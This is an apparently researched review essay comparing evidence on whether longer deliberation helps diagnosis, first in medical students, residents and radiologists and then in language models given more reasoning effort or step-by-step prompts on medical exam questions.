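*Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* (2018) challenges supporters of reflection more than the McMaster studies do, because it tested a structured procedure rather than loose instructions. The researchers randomly assigned 186 fourth- and fifth-year students in Dublin to three groups and gave them four cases, whose correct diagnoses included appendicitis and colon cancer. One group wrote down its first impression. The other two filled in a reflection table, one with two alternative diagnoses and the other with six.

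The first-impression group got 0.47 of its cases right. The reflecting groups finished at 0.42 and 0.41, having started at 0.49 and 0.45. None of the differences between the groups' final scores was significant. (Students whom the researchers had asked for six alternatives came up with three on average, so the long version was less different from the short one than it sounds.)

The reflecting students changed their diagnosis in 70 cases, correcting an error in 30 and giving up a correct diagnosis in 40. Slow cases cannot explain those 40 errors, because each student already had the right answer before reflecting. But a split of 40 to 30 could easily occur by chance. The trial shows that reflection did not help these students, but it remains uncertain whether it harmed them on balance.

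The correct diagnosis appeared in about 70% of the students' tables, though students who name several diseases will naturally include the right one more often than students who name one. In many cases, then, the student thought of the right disease, set out the evidence for it, and still chose another. This suggests that these students knew of the disease but did not know which findings should have settled the matter, and filling in a table could not teach them that.

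Doctors with more training benefit more from reconsidering their answers. *Blink or think* analysed keystrokes from 500 residents sitting an American certification examination in internal medicine in 2010. On 80 diagnosis questions, they changed 12% of their answers, and a change from wrong to right was almost twice as likely as the reverse. The study adjusted for question difficulty and resident ability, found a complex relationship between time and accuracy, and concluded that further reflection helps, especially on complex cases. The questions were multiple choice, so the right answer was always listed, which probably made errors easier to correct than on a ward. The residents also chose which answers to revisit, whereas the Dublin students had to reflect on everything.

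### Long looks at mammograms

Researchers have looked for harm from deliberation in breast screening too, where a radiologist decides from X-ray images whether to recall a woman for more tests. Carney, Bogart and colleagues, in *Association Between Time Spent Interpreting, Level of Confidence and Accuracy* (2012), timed 119 American radiologists over 11,484 readings. Among women with cancer, each additional minute of viewing was associated with a 12% higher chance of a correct recall. Among women without cancer, each additional minute was associated with a higher chance of a false alarm, ranging from 20% higher when the radiologist lacked confidence to 42% higher when they were very confident.

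Because few women in a screening programme have cancer, those percentages translate into very unequal numbers. Suppose that five of 1,000 women have cancer, and that a radiologist recalls four of them along with 100 of the healthy women. If the percentages are taken at face value, a radiologist who spent an extra minute on each woman would find about 0.5 more cancers and recall another 38 healthy women (using the 38% figure for readings of neutral confidence).

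The radiologists chose how long to look at each image, which is a good reason not to take the result at face value. A shadow that resembles a tumour takes time to examine and often leads to a recall, whether or not it turns out to be cancer. Carney and colleagues report that radiologists looked longer at images that led to a recall, whether or not the woman had cancer and at every level of confidence. They adjusted for breast density, the type of abnormality and the reader's experience, but no such adjustment can capture everything that makes a particular image puzzling to a particular reader. Differences in how suspicious the images looked could therefore explain the whole pattern, even if the extra viewing time had no effect.

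Nodine, Mello-Thoms and colleagues, in *Time course of perception and decision making during mammographic interpretation* (2002), found that experienced readers detected most lesions within 25 seconds. Longer searches turned up few new lesions and came with a higher risk of error. The study had only nine readers, six of them trainees. Readers also find the obvious lesions first, so what remains after 25 seconds is harder to judge, and later decisions will be worse even if the extra looking does no harm.

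In a stronger test, Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues (2024) showed chest X-rays and heart tracings to residents and senior physicians for fixed periods (*The influence of viewing time on visual diagnostic accuracy*). When the doctors saw the images for a second or less, they detected 78% of the abnormal X-rays and 67% of the abnormal tracings. A second experiment extended the viewing time to as much as 20 seconds. Pelaccia and colleagues report that with longer viewing, the doctors caught slightly more abnormalities but also raised more false alarms, so overall accuracy hardly changed between 5 and 20 seconds.

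In this experiment, an image's difficulty could not affect how long anyone looked at it, and detections and false alarms still rose together, as they had in mammography. So a longer look probably makes doctors somewhat more willing to call an image abnormal. A few more false alarms may be worth accepting in an emergency department to catch a collapsed lung, but in screening they mean unnecessary tests for healthy women. The experiment also provides little evidence about minutes of deliberate thought, since no exposure lasted longer than 20 seconds.

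### Why this is no argument for trusting instinct

Some scholars have recommended that doctors rely on something close to gut feeling instead of slowing down, citing research on "unconscious thought". In a typical experiment, people read about a complicated choice, and then some think it over while others do a puzzle for the same length of time. In some early studies the puzzle group chose better, supposedly because the unconscious mind can handle more information at once than conscious thought can. In 2010, De Vries and colleagues reported the same effect among clinical psychology students who spent four minutes on a word puzzle before diagnosing two complex psychiatric cases.

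Vadillo, Kostopoulou and Shanks (2015), in *A critical review and meta-analysis of the unconscious thought effect*, pooled that study with later attempts to replicate it in medical decisions. The combined effect in favour of distraction was 0.14 (95% confidence interval −0.16 to 0.43), which is not significantly different from zero. Distraction seemed, if anything, to make experts slightly worse and novices slightly better, though neither effect was significant on its own. Supporters of the theory had expected experts to benefit most.

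In the same pooled studies, deliberation did not consistently outperform distraction or an immediate answer. In one of them, by Woolley and colleagues, family physicians could think about each difficult case for as long as they liked, but half of them answered within seven seconds. Vadillo and colleagues repeat the suggestion that doctors do most of their reasoning while they are still reading the case, which would leave little for a pause or a distracting puzzle to affect.

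This meta-analysis tests distraction, which is different from trusting a first impression. But the case for preferring intuition on hard problems relied heavily on the unconscious thought effect, and is weak without that effect. The knowledge view does not provide another reason to prefer intuition on such problems, because it predicts that a first impression is only as good as the experience behind it. On this view, instinct deserves some trust when an expert is judging a familiar disease, but very little when a novice is judging a rare one.

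### The reply from the defenders of reflection

Mamede and Schmidt have an obvious answer to much of this, which is that structured reflection gives residents a specific task, while telling them to be careful or to reconsider only gives them more time. The Dublin paper cites a review they wrote in which instructions that drew attention to the evidence in the case worked substantially better than general advice to take care.

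The McMaster researchers largely accept the distinction. Monteiro and colleagues acknowledged in 2015 that the more intensive procedures, in which doctors chart symptoms against possible diagnoses, had shown some success. Pelaccia and colleagues warn teachers against phrases such as "be careful" and "consider all the data" because these phrases do not work. They want the teacher of a trainee who has missed a diagnosis to point out the findings that did not fit the trainee's first idea. This is close to a step in deliberate reflection. So neither side now defends simply telling doctors to slow down.

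The reply is convincing for the 2014 and 2015 studies. It is less convincing for the Dublin trial, which used a version of the structured procedure. However, the participants in that trial were students, and Mamede's own work had already found that students gain little from the procedure on cases with distracting findings. The Bern trial also weakens the reply, because doctors who simply returned to the case did not do significantly worse than doctors who had a structured task.

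The two sides still disagree about how many errors a doctor could repair from knowledge they already have. The experiments on reflection allow a rough estimate. In the 2010 study of availability bias, reflection recovered about a fifth of the marks that second-year residents had lost on the misleading cases. In the study of distracting findings, residents who reflected made about a sixth fewer errors. In Bern, a second look recovered about a twentieth of the lost marks. Reflection left most errors uncorrected, even on cases that researchers chose because first impressions fail on them.

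That favours the McMaster side, but it does not prove that the doctors lacked the knowledge each time, because reflection may not retrieve everything a doctor knows. To find out, researchers would have to test separately whether each doctor knew the findings that distinguish the right disease from the wrong one, and then see whose errors reflection corrected.

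## The case for fitting the amount of reasoning to the task

In the experiments on clinicians, reflection helped residents on hard cases but made no difference on easy ones, and it often did not help students. The task-fitting view predicts this pattern because it holds that deliberation helps only on problems that are hard for a person but still within their knowledge. Mamede and Schmidt, the main advocates of reflection, come close to this view when they write that reflection works only if a problem's difficulty suits the doctor's knowledge.

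The claim that the right amount of reasoning depends on the task can fit any result, so its supporters have to specify in advance which cases will benefit from deliberation. The evidence from humans suggests four conditions for a benefit.

### Four conditions from the human evidence

Case difficulty has the most direct support as a basis for deciding how much to reason. In *Effects of reflective practice on the accuracy of medical diagnoses* (Mamede, Schmidt and Penaforte, 2008), 42 Brazilian medical residents diagnosed 16 cases, some by pattern recognition and some by reflection. Reflection made no significant difference to accuracy overall. It appeared to help more with complex cases than with simple ones, but that difference only just reached statistical significance.

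A follow-up that Mamede and Schmidt describe included students as well as residents. Reflection raised residents' accuracy by more than 35% on the difficult cases but had no effect on the simple ones. Students who reflected did better on the simple cases than when they answered intuitively, but worse on the complex ones. So the difficulty of a case has to be judged relative to the person diagnosing it. The evidence that reflection harms students on complex cases is weaker than the evidence that it doesn't help them. In *Conscious thought beats deliberation without attention in diagnostic decision-making* (Mamede, Schmidt and colleagues, 2010), doctors again did better on complex problems after conscious thought, but novices did not benefit.

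In the dermatology experiment by Costa Filho and colleagues, reflection helped most on the easier images, which at first seems to count against fitting the amount of reasoning to the task. On the six easier lesions, students who reflected got 77% right and the crossword group got 60%. On the six harder ones, the gap was only six points and not statistically significant. These results fit the view if the harder lesions were beyond the students, but the researchers sorted the lesions by difficulty after seeing the scores, and anyone can explain a null result afterwards by calling the cases too easy or too hard.

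The second condition, sufficient knowledge, is tied to difficulty because how hard a case is depends on what the person knows. Researchers have mostly used stage of training as a stand-in for what each person knew, which weakens the evidence for this condition. *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* offers a rival explanation for why students don't benefit from reflection. It suggests that novices already reason analytically when asked for their first impression, which would leave reflection little to add. That could explain why reflection doesn't help students, but not why it would make them less accurate.

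The third condition is a misleading first impression, such as one that comes from a recent patient or a distracting finding. *Reflection in Medical Diagnosis* (Mamede and Schmidt, 2017) adds studies in which the patient's behaviour misled doctors. Doctors read vignettes that differed only in whether the patient was disruptive. They made more errors with disruptive patients and corrected them by reflecting. This is good evidence because the clinical facts were identical and the behaviour had evidently kept doctors from using what they knew. The paper also reviews 31 empirical studies and finds consistent benefits only when doctors used reflection to check an existing diagnosis against the evidence in the case.

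Whether the task is verbal or visual is the least settled of the four. Doctors learn explicit rules for spotting melanoma, such as checking a mole's asymmetry, border, colour and diameter. But *Categorization-driven perceptual learning changes perceived similarity* (2026) cites research suggesting that skill with skin lesions depends more on recognition learned from many examples, which is hard to put into words. Verbal descriptions can even interfere. Experienced clinicians who first diagnosed from a complete and accurate written description later did worse with the photograph than those who had started with the photograph. However, Costa Filho's students worked from images alone and still benefited from listing visual features. Going back to an image may help in a way that replacing it with words does not, but these experiments don't separate the two.

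### Six tasks in which thinking makes people worse

Outside medicine, psychologists have found tasks that people do worse when they think in words. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (2024; published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025), Liu, Geng and colleagues asked whether such tasks would also reveal where chain-of-thought prompting harms language models. They picked six, built much larger versions of them and compared direct answers with step-by-step reasoning. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones have since replaced them. The table gives the results for two models that did all six tasks.

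| Task | GPT-4o, direct → reasoning | Claude 3 Opus, direct → reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial grammar, % correct | 87.5 → 64.4 | 70.7 → 62.7 |
| Matching faces, % correct | 64.0 → 51.2 | 44.0 → 29.6 |
| Labels with exceptions, rounds needed (fewer is better) | 2.9 → 12.5 | 2.4 → 5.5 |
| Logical inconsistency, % correct (one of three datasets) | 53.2 → 93.9 | 62.7 → 58.8 |
| Tilting cups of water, % correct | 38 → 40 | 42 → 38 |
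| Choosing an apartment, % correct (clearest choices) | 80 → 87 | 72 → 84 |

The grammar task tests implicit statistical learning, which means picking up a pattern from examples without being able to state it. In a simplified grammar, strings of letters might have to begin with T or V, continue with any number of Xs and end in S, so TXXS would belong but TXVS would not. People often sort new strings correctly without knowing how, and in some studies they do worse when told to find the rule. Liu and colleagues gave each model 15 example strings and asked whether a new one fitted, a test on which guessing would score 50%.

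The paper's most quoted figure, a drop of 36.3 percentage points, comes from this task. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 57.7% on a subset of the problems, while GPT-4o scored 94.0% on the same subset when answering directly. The researchers compared two different models because they could not turn off o1-preview's reasoning. But GPT-4o scored only 62.5% when it reasoned step by step, apparently on the same subset, so reasoning probably accounts for most of the gap. The effect varied widely between models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant change, and several Llama models lost only about two points, though their scores without reasoning were already not far above guessing.

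Sorting skin lesions is a reasonable clinical analogy, since experts learn to recognize patterns that explicit rules describe poorly. A learned pattern can also be a prejudice, and then disrupting it is desirable. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this idea to tests of implicit bias.

Liu and colleagues tested visual recognition by showing models a face and asking them to find the same person among five candidates. All the faces matched on seven features, including age group, eye colour and hair type, so a verbal description was nearly useless. People who describe a face in words later recognise it less well, an effect called verbal overshadowing. All six models scored lower with reasoning, although for one the drop was not significant. A radiologist comparing this year's mammogram with last year's might face a similar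 problem, because "a dense area near the top" may describe both images without capturing the slight change that matters.

In the task on rules with exceptions, models learned labels for ten vehicles by guessing and receiving feedback, going through the list up to 15 times. One feature predicted the label for eight of the ten. Each vehicle also had a unique licence plate, so a model could get all ten right by remembering which label went with which plate. When GPT-4o answered directly, it got everything right by the second or third round. When it reasoned, it stayed at about eight out of ten, apparently because it kept applying the rule that almost worked. Strong instructions to match the plates restored its performance even when it reasoned.

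A clinical analogy would be a patient with chest pain and an abnormal heart tracing. Such a tracing usually suggests a new heart problem, but according to the patient's record, it has looked like that for years. A model that reasons from the general rule might overlook that note. However, Liu and colleagues tested no medical tasks, and their task about vehicles and licence plates is very different from cardiology.

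### Why the other three effects did not carry over

People who try to explain how two contradictory statements could both be true become worse at noticing the contradiction. The psychologists who found this chose participants without training in logic, whereas language models have learned a lot of it from their training text. Liu and colleagues think this is why reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy from near chance to 94%. But Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus, which did relatively well without reasoning, lost about four to eight points with it on the two larger datasets, so the human effect may have partly carried over to language models.

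In the water task, people judge more accurately when they imagine tilting the cups than when they think in words. Models have no physical experience of pouring, and reasoning made no significant difference to any of the five tested. With only 100 problems, the test could have missed a moderate effect.

The apartment task comes from one of the early experiments on unconscious thought, in which people seemed to choose better after a distracting task. They saw 48 statements about four apartments for four seconds each, too much to hold in memory. The models could refer to all 320 statements and add up the pros and cons, so reasoning mostly helped, although Llama 3.1 70B often failed to produce an answer after reasoning. However, the effect in people may not have been real. Vadillo and colleagues cite a large meta-analysis by Nieuwenstein and colleagues that found no benefit from distraction in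 choices of this type.

These explanations are sensible, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have removed the effect themselves when they changed the tasks to suit models. A model with limited memory might choose apartments less well after deliberating, as people supposedly do.

### Can results about people predict results about models?

The argument for this inference is that some difficulties come from the task itself. Small differences between faces are hard to put into words, for people and models alike, and a search for general rules will tend to miss arbitrary exceptions. Liu and colleagues tested how well the approach finds failures by comparing their 50 results with 378 earlier comparisons of direct answers and chain-of-thought prompting. They drew 100,000 random samples of 50 from the earlier set, and none had as large an average loss as their own results. The 50 results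 come from only six tasks, so they are not independent and the test overstates the certainty, but the approach clearly finds failures.

Models and people also tend to take longer on the same problems. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, describe work by de Varda and colleagues on seven reasoning tasks. The length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces correlated with human response times at 0.57 within tasks and 0.97 across them. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) extends the finding to inferring the best explanation for a set of observations, the form of reasoning closest to diagnosis.

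But similar timing is weak evidence of similar thinking, because different processes can both take longer on harder problems. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) compared right and wrong answers to the same problem and found that models use more tokens on their wrong answers, while people spend less time on theirs. Doctors may be more like the models in this respect, since slower answers to a given case were usually less accurate in the licensing-examination study by Sherbino and colleagues.

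How closely models match human timing also depends on how they were trained. Hu and Wang cite evidence that models trained to imitate another model's reasoning traces match human timing much less well than the models they imitate (an average correlation of 0.34, against 0.64). A finding about one model may therefore not hold even for a smaller model derived from it.

Reasoning can also do harm for reasons that have nothing to do with human psychology. Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, asked models to infer hidden rules from records of games. On one unusual chess rule, models without built-in reasoning, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, succeeded 55–65% of the time, and reasoning models less than 25%. The comparison is between different models, and GPT-4o graded all the answers, including its own. More useful is the paper's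 simple mathematical account of what a reasoning step does:

error after a step = (1 − γα) × error before it − γ × noise

Here γ is how far the step shifts the model's current answer, and α, between −1 and 1, is how well the step addresses the remaining error. A relevant step (α near 1) shrinks the error, an irrelevant one (α near 0) only adds noise, and a misleading one (α below 0) makes the error grow. Jin and colleagues conclude that accuracy peaks at a certain length of reasoning and then falls. This requires later steps to be worse than earlier ones, because if all steps were equally good, the average squared error would only rise or only fall. Later steps may well be worse once a model has used up the relevant findings.

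Human experiments are therefore a good guide to where to look for harm in models, but not to how large it will be.

### What the view predicts for clinical models

The task-fitting view makes three predictions about a model that tackles the same clinical tasks with and without reasoning:

1. On hard written cases, reasoning should improve diagnosis if the model has the relevant medical knowledge. It should add little on textbook cases, and little or nothing on cases beyond the model's knowledge.
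2. On medical images, reasoning should add little or do harm, especially when the decisive feature is hard to describe. Given the dermatology result, this is the shakiest of the three.
3. On simple extraction from text, such as copying a blood pressure from a clinic note, reasoning should add little and sometimes introduce errors, because there is nothing to work out.

A recent non-medical result fits the prediction about extraction. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested models on simple operations on strings of characters, such as recognising palindromes. Reasoning made Qwen3.6-27B worse on some of them and made almost no difference to Gemma4-31B, whose score was already close to perfect.

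Similar gains on all three kinds of task would favour the reflection view. The knowledge view would gain support if reasoning barely helped even on hard written cases, while a model with more medical knowledge did much better. A fair test also has to confirm that the setting changed how much the model reasoned. When Hu and Wang raised the reasoning effort of two OpenAI models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, from low to high, the models' reasoning traces on arithmetic problems hardly got longer.

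A case that was hard for GPT-4o in 2024 may be easy for a model released in 2026, so the benefit of reasoning on any fixed set of cases should eventually shrink as models improve.

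## Does longer reasoning make models better at diagnostic cases?

The task-fitting view predicts that reasoning will help a model most on hard written cases that are still within its medical knowledge. The cleanest test is to give one model the same questions with more and less reasoning, changing nothing else. Some researchers have done this. Others have told models without reasoning training to think step by step, or have measured the length of the reasoning traces behind right and wrong answers. Neither a bad result from a step-by-step prompt nor a long trace behind a wrong answer shows that a higher effort setting does harm, although people cite all three kinds of study as evidence on whether models "overthink".

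Most of the evidence comes from exam questions, which supply all the facts and usually a list of possible answers. This evidence is therefore a poor guide to how longer reasoning affects work with patient records, images or new information.

### Raising the effort of a reasoning model

Bi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Efficiency Frontiers of Thinking Budget in Medical Reasoning*, tested two families of open models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, on 15 sets of 200 multiple-choice questions. They had each model answer without reasoning, with a fixed reasoning budget of 64 to 1,024 tokens, or with no set limit. Small models improved by 15–20% and large ones by 5–10%. Most of the improvement came within the first 256 tokens (roughly 200 words), and budgets above 512 tokens added little.

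Accuracy levelled off sooner on cardiovascular questions, the easiest in the study, than on neurology questions, the hardest, as the task-fitting view predicts. It is less obvious why small models gained the most, since they have less medical knowledge and should more often have lacked the facts they needed. The multiple-choice format may explain it, because a model that could not have named the disease may still be able to rule out some of the listed answers.

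Bi and colleagues also fitted a formula to their results:

accuracy = 0.08 × ln(budget + 1) + terms for model size and question difficulty

The formula cannot be right as printed, because it implies that going from no reasoning to 256 tokens adds 44 percentage points (0.08 × ln 257 = 0.44), more than twice the largest reported improvement. A logarithmic curve also never levels off, because each doubling of the budget adds the same amount. The measured scores are a better guide than the formula.

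The DeepSeek-R1 results also need some caution. Those models have no budget control, so the researchers let each one finish its trace, cut the trace to length and made the model answer from what was left. A trace cut off partway is different from one planned to be short. A model trained always to reason may also answer unusually badly without its reasoning. Both problems would make reasoning look more valuable than it is.

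One of their cases shows how uneven the benefit can be. A 39-year-old woman has had numbness, pain and growing weakness in her limbs for eight months. Her doctors found diabetes two months ago, and a blood test shows an abnormal antibody protein, which the answer key gives as the cause. With unlimited reasoning, the largest Qwen3 model went back and forth for more than 2,400 words before it picked up that her symptoms began six months before anyone found the diabetes. It then chose the protein. (The timing is weaker evidence than it sounds, because diabetes often goes undiagnosed for years.)

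The same model also gave the right answer with no reasoning. At 256 and 512 tokens of reasoning, the range that Bi and colleagues recommend for standard diagnosis, it named three or four causes instead of one. By contrast, three smaller Qwen3 models gave the right answer as their sole diagnosis only when they had unlimited reasoning.

In *Medmarks*, the broadest test of effort settings, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) ran two open OpenAI models from 2025, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, at low, medium and high effort on a large collection of medical benchmarks. More effort improved scores on almost every dataset. Each model and its questions stayed the same across settings, so the effort setting is the only plausible cause. Hu and Wang had found that this setting barely lengthened the same two models' traces on arithmetic, but it clearly affected their scores on medical questions.

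The two exceptions were PubMedQA and MedHALT-NOTA. PubMedQA consists of yes-or-no questions about a provided research abstract, so they often require little reasoning. MedHALT-NOTA tests whether a model will pick "none of the above" when every other option is wrong. Reasoning at length about each option may lead a model to accept a wrong one, though Warner and colleagues do not test that explanation.

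The improvements were consistent but not necessarily large. Warner and colleagues rank models by win rate, a weighted average of how often each beats the others. Going from medium to high effort raised gpt-oss-120b's win rate from 0.577 to 0.587. Medical training made about four times as much difference. Google's medical model MedGemma 27B scored 0.502, against 0.461 for Gemma 3 27B, the general model it is based on. This comparison gives the knowledge view some support, though win rates don't measure accuracy and medical training can change more than a model's knowledge.

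Stronger models have less room to improve. In August 2025, Antaki, Mikhail and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5 and its two smaller versions on 260 questions from a course for eye specialists (*Performance of GPT-5 Frontier Models in Ophthalmology Question Answering*). The questions are behind a paywall, so the models are less likely to have seen them in training.

| Model | Low effort, % correct | Medium effort, % correct | High effort, % correct |
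|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.0 | 95.4 | 96.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.7 | 94.2 | 94.2 |
| GPT-5-nano | 77.3 | 82.3 | 83.1 |

GPT-5 answered four more of the 260 questions correctly at high effort than at low effort, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-5-nano, the smallest and weakest of the three models, gained 15. GPT-5 improved mostly on questions that human test-takers had found difficult, where it rose from 90.5% to 94.3%. On moderately difficult questions it fell from 100% to 99.3%. This pattern again fits the task-fitting view, though the differences are only a handful of questions in a single run.

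The full test left out the most useful comparison, between some reasoning and none. Antaki and colleagues tried a minimal setting, at which GPT-5 produced no reasoning tokens, on only 26 questions before dropping it. GPT-5 got 22 of them right at that setting, 26 at low effort, 25 at medium and 24 at high. In the full test, it used an average of only 172 reasoning tokens per question at low effort. If the gap on those 26 questions is real, most of the benefit comes from the first couple of hundred tokens, as Bi and colleagues also found, but 26 questions are far too few to establish this.

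The strongest models of December 2026 are well ahead of GPT-5 and have almost nothing left to gain on examination questions like these. In *The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios*, Bajwa, Hoyt and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro 162 written cases in early 2026 without answer options. It got 18 wrong according to the answer key, but the researchers judged 17 of those answers clinically reasonable. More reasoning cannot raise a score much when most of the answers marked wrong are already reasonable. Researchers will need harder cases to find out whether reasoning effort still matters for the newest models.

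### Strong results that do not isolate reasoning

Two papers in *Science* in 2026 reported more striking results, but neither shows how much of the success came from reasoning. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's o1-preview, a 2024 model, on 143 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model included the correct diagnosis in its differential in 78% of cases and put it first in 52%. Earlier results from GPT-4, which had no reasoning training, were available for 70 of the cases. On those, o1-preview gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one 88.6% of the time, compared with 72.9% for GPT-4.

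They also tested the full o1 model on the records of 76 real emergency patients in Boston. Using only what was known at triage, when staff first assess a patient, o1 gave the exact or a very close diagnosis in 67% of cases. Two experienced physicians did so in 55% and 50%. The doctors who graded the answers were not told which came from the model and could almost never identify them.

This is strong evidence that o1 was good at diagnosis, but weak evidence that reasoning was the cause, because o1 and GPT-4 are different models and the newer one may have more medical knowledge. To separate the effects of reasoning and knowledge, the researchers would have had to run o1 with less reasoning. Its advantage over GPT-4 was also uneven. On five cases about managing patients, o1-preview scored a median of 89% and GPT-4 scored 42%. On six well-known diagnostic cases, the difference was small and not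 statistically significant. o1-preview also did not include significantly more of the diagnoses that are dangerous to miss.

Microsoft's MAI-DxO differs from a single model in even more ways, since it coordinates several AI agents that question a simulated patient, order tests and debate possible diagnoses. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reports that it was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives the scores as 83% for the system and 36% for generalists who could look things up. The study did not include specialists, who would normally handle such cases.

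IT之家 also reports that, according to the study's data, much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, and Microsoft's coordination added to it. The best results came with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. So knowledge, reasoning, the choice of tests and the debate between agents all contributed to the 83%, and the total doesn't show how much each one added. A hospital should not expect a similar improvement from turning up the effort setting on an ordinary chatbot.

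Comparing different models can be a misleading way to judge whether reasoning helps. In the rankings by Warner and colleagues, GPT-5.2 at medium effort had a win rate of 0.624 on questions with checkable answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its reasoning mode off had 0.626. Many of the prompts told every model to think step by step before answering, so Claude could still reason in its reply, and the similar win rates don't show that reasoning is unnecessary.

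Comparing two versions of the same model, one trained to reason and one not, comes closer to isolating the effect of reasoning. Warner and colleagues found that the reasoning version usually did better, except in the Ministral family, where it did worse on almost every dataset, sometimes by a lot. They could not tell whether the Ministral reasoning models had forgotten medical knowledge during the extra training, had received too little of that training, or had some other problem. This result concerns how developers trained the models, so it does not show that users would get better answers by turning reasoning down.

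### A medical model that did worse step by step

The strongest evidence against reasoning comes from MedGemma 4B, a small medical model that Google released in 2025. In *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) gave the model 4,183 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance examinations. They asked each question twice, once requesting only the letter of the answer and once telling the model to think step by step first.

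| | Right when step by step | Wrong when step by step |
|---|---|---|
| **Right when direct** | 1,511 | 750 |
| **Wrong when direct** | 512 | 1,410 |

Step-by-step prompting corrected 512 wrong answers but spoiled 750 right ones. The net loss is 238 questions, and 238 out of 4,183 is 5.7 percentage points. A gap this size is very unlikely to be chance. (The paper gives overall scores of 47.6% for direct answers and 41.9% for step-by-step ones, while the table implies 54.1% and 48.4%. The gap is the same in both, but one set of figures must be wrong.)

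Some of the spoiled answers would be dangerous in practice. One question concerned poisoning by organophosphates, which are found in some pesticides. They block an enzyme that clears the nerve signal acetylcholine, so the signal builds up. In its step-by-step answer, the model identified the poisoning and correctly described atropine as the antidote. It then continued reasoning and chose neostigmine, a drug that blocks the same enzyme and would make the patient worse. On another question, the model noted that colchicine treats acute gout, then discussed side effects and first-line alternatives, and finally chose allopurinol, which is used for long-term prevention.

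Some of the 750 may not be reasoning errors. The researchers capped each reply at 256 tokens, and their software took the first valid letter it found as the answer. In a question about a baby with white patches in the mouth, the model was still going through the options when it reached the cap, and the software recorded A, the first option the model had discussed. The paper gives the chosen letter for two more spoiled answers, both A. Sadanandan and Behzadan respond that their software failed to find a letter in only 2.1% of step-by-step replies, but that figure does not count replies in which it found the wrong letter.

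MedGemma 4B was also unstable in ways unrelated to reasoning. It changed its answer 59% of the time when the researchers reordered the options. Step-by-step prompting did worse than direct answering when the prompt had no worked examples, but it did better, by 40.8% to 35.7%, when the researchers put three before each question. Both methods still scored lower with the examples than direct answering did without them. The harm from step-by-step prompting therefore depended partly on the rest of the prompt.

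The study is a good reason to test "think step by step" before adding it to a small medical model's prompts. It is much weaker evidence about models trained to reason, for which raising the effort setting helped on nearly all of the datasets Warner and colleagues used.

### How a model could reason its way out of a right answer

Sadanandan and Behzadan think that longer reasoning gives errors more chances to compound. If each step had a 2% chance of introducing a mistake that the model never corrects, the chance of at least one such mistake would be 18% after 10 steps and 45% after 30. These figures are only illustrative, because real models sometimes notice and correct mistakes, and a wrong remark about one option may not affect the final choice.

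The researchers' evidence for compounding is thin. They read 200 of the answers that reasoning had spoiled and found that about 91% were longer than 500 characters, but they give no such figure for the 512 answers that reasoning corrected. If those were equally long, length would not explain the failures. The types of error may be more informative. About a third of the sampled failures applied a correct concept wrongly, and about a quarter contradicted themselves.

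The organophosphate case suggests a different mechanism, in which the model reaches the right answer and then abandons it. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) looked for this in *Thinking Past the Answer* by forcing the model to answer at each line break in its reasoning, using only what it had written so far. They counted a case as "harmful overthinking" if the model gave the right answer at some point but finished with a wrong one, and treated any further reasoning as merely verbose if the model kept the right answer.

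Most of the tests used questions about images and diagrams, and none of the benchmarks was medical. On one set of visual mathematics problems, a model called MM-Eureka scored 67.9% when it answered immediately and 72.8% with its normal reasoning. It would have scored 82.4% if it had always stopped at its first correct answer. Reasoning helped overall, even though the model reached a correct answer and then changed it on nearly one problem in ten. A clinical model could behave the same way, so a few alarming cases like the organophosphate one cannot show that reasoning does more harm than good.

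No one could achieve the 82.4% in practice, because only someone with the answer key would know when to stop. The figure also includes lucky guesses. A model that picked at random from four options at each of ten points in its trace would pick the right answer at least once 94% of the time. Caldarella and colleagues point out that lost answers were more common on questions without listed options (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%), which is the opposite of what guessing would produce. This is a fair reply, but it does not show how much of the multiple-choice figure is luck.

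They also tested methods that end reasoning early, which removed up to half of the unnecessary text but did not reduce harmful overthinking. Ending reasoning early evidently does not help if it cuts off good and bad reasoning alike.

The Dublin students who filled in reflection tables also abandoned some right diagnoses and corrected some wrong ones. Whether reflection helps depends on the net change, because the abandoned answers alone would make it look harmful and the corrected ones alone would make it look helpful. For models trained to reason, the net change has mostly been positive on medical questions.

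### Longer traces behind wrong answers

Many claims about overthinking rest on the finding that models write more when they are wrong. In *Medical reasoning in LLMs*, Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar (2025) tested DeepSeek R1 on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination. It got 93 right, and its reasoning tended to be longer on the seven it got wrong. Answers with fewer than 5,000 characters of reasoning were usually correct, and the researchers suggest using that length as a practical threshold for confidence.

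Bajwa and colleagues likewise report that wrong answers typically came with longer reasoning, though they do not give separate averages for right and wrong answers. In one surgical case, DeepSeek R1 took 56 steps, contradicted itself, and reached a wrong answer. They also found that Gemini 3 Pro was more accurate than DeepSeek R1 and used fewer than half as many steps. But Gemini 3 Pro was a newer and generally stronger model, so this does not show that R1 would have done better with fewer steps.

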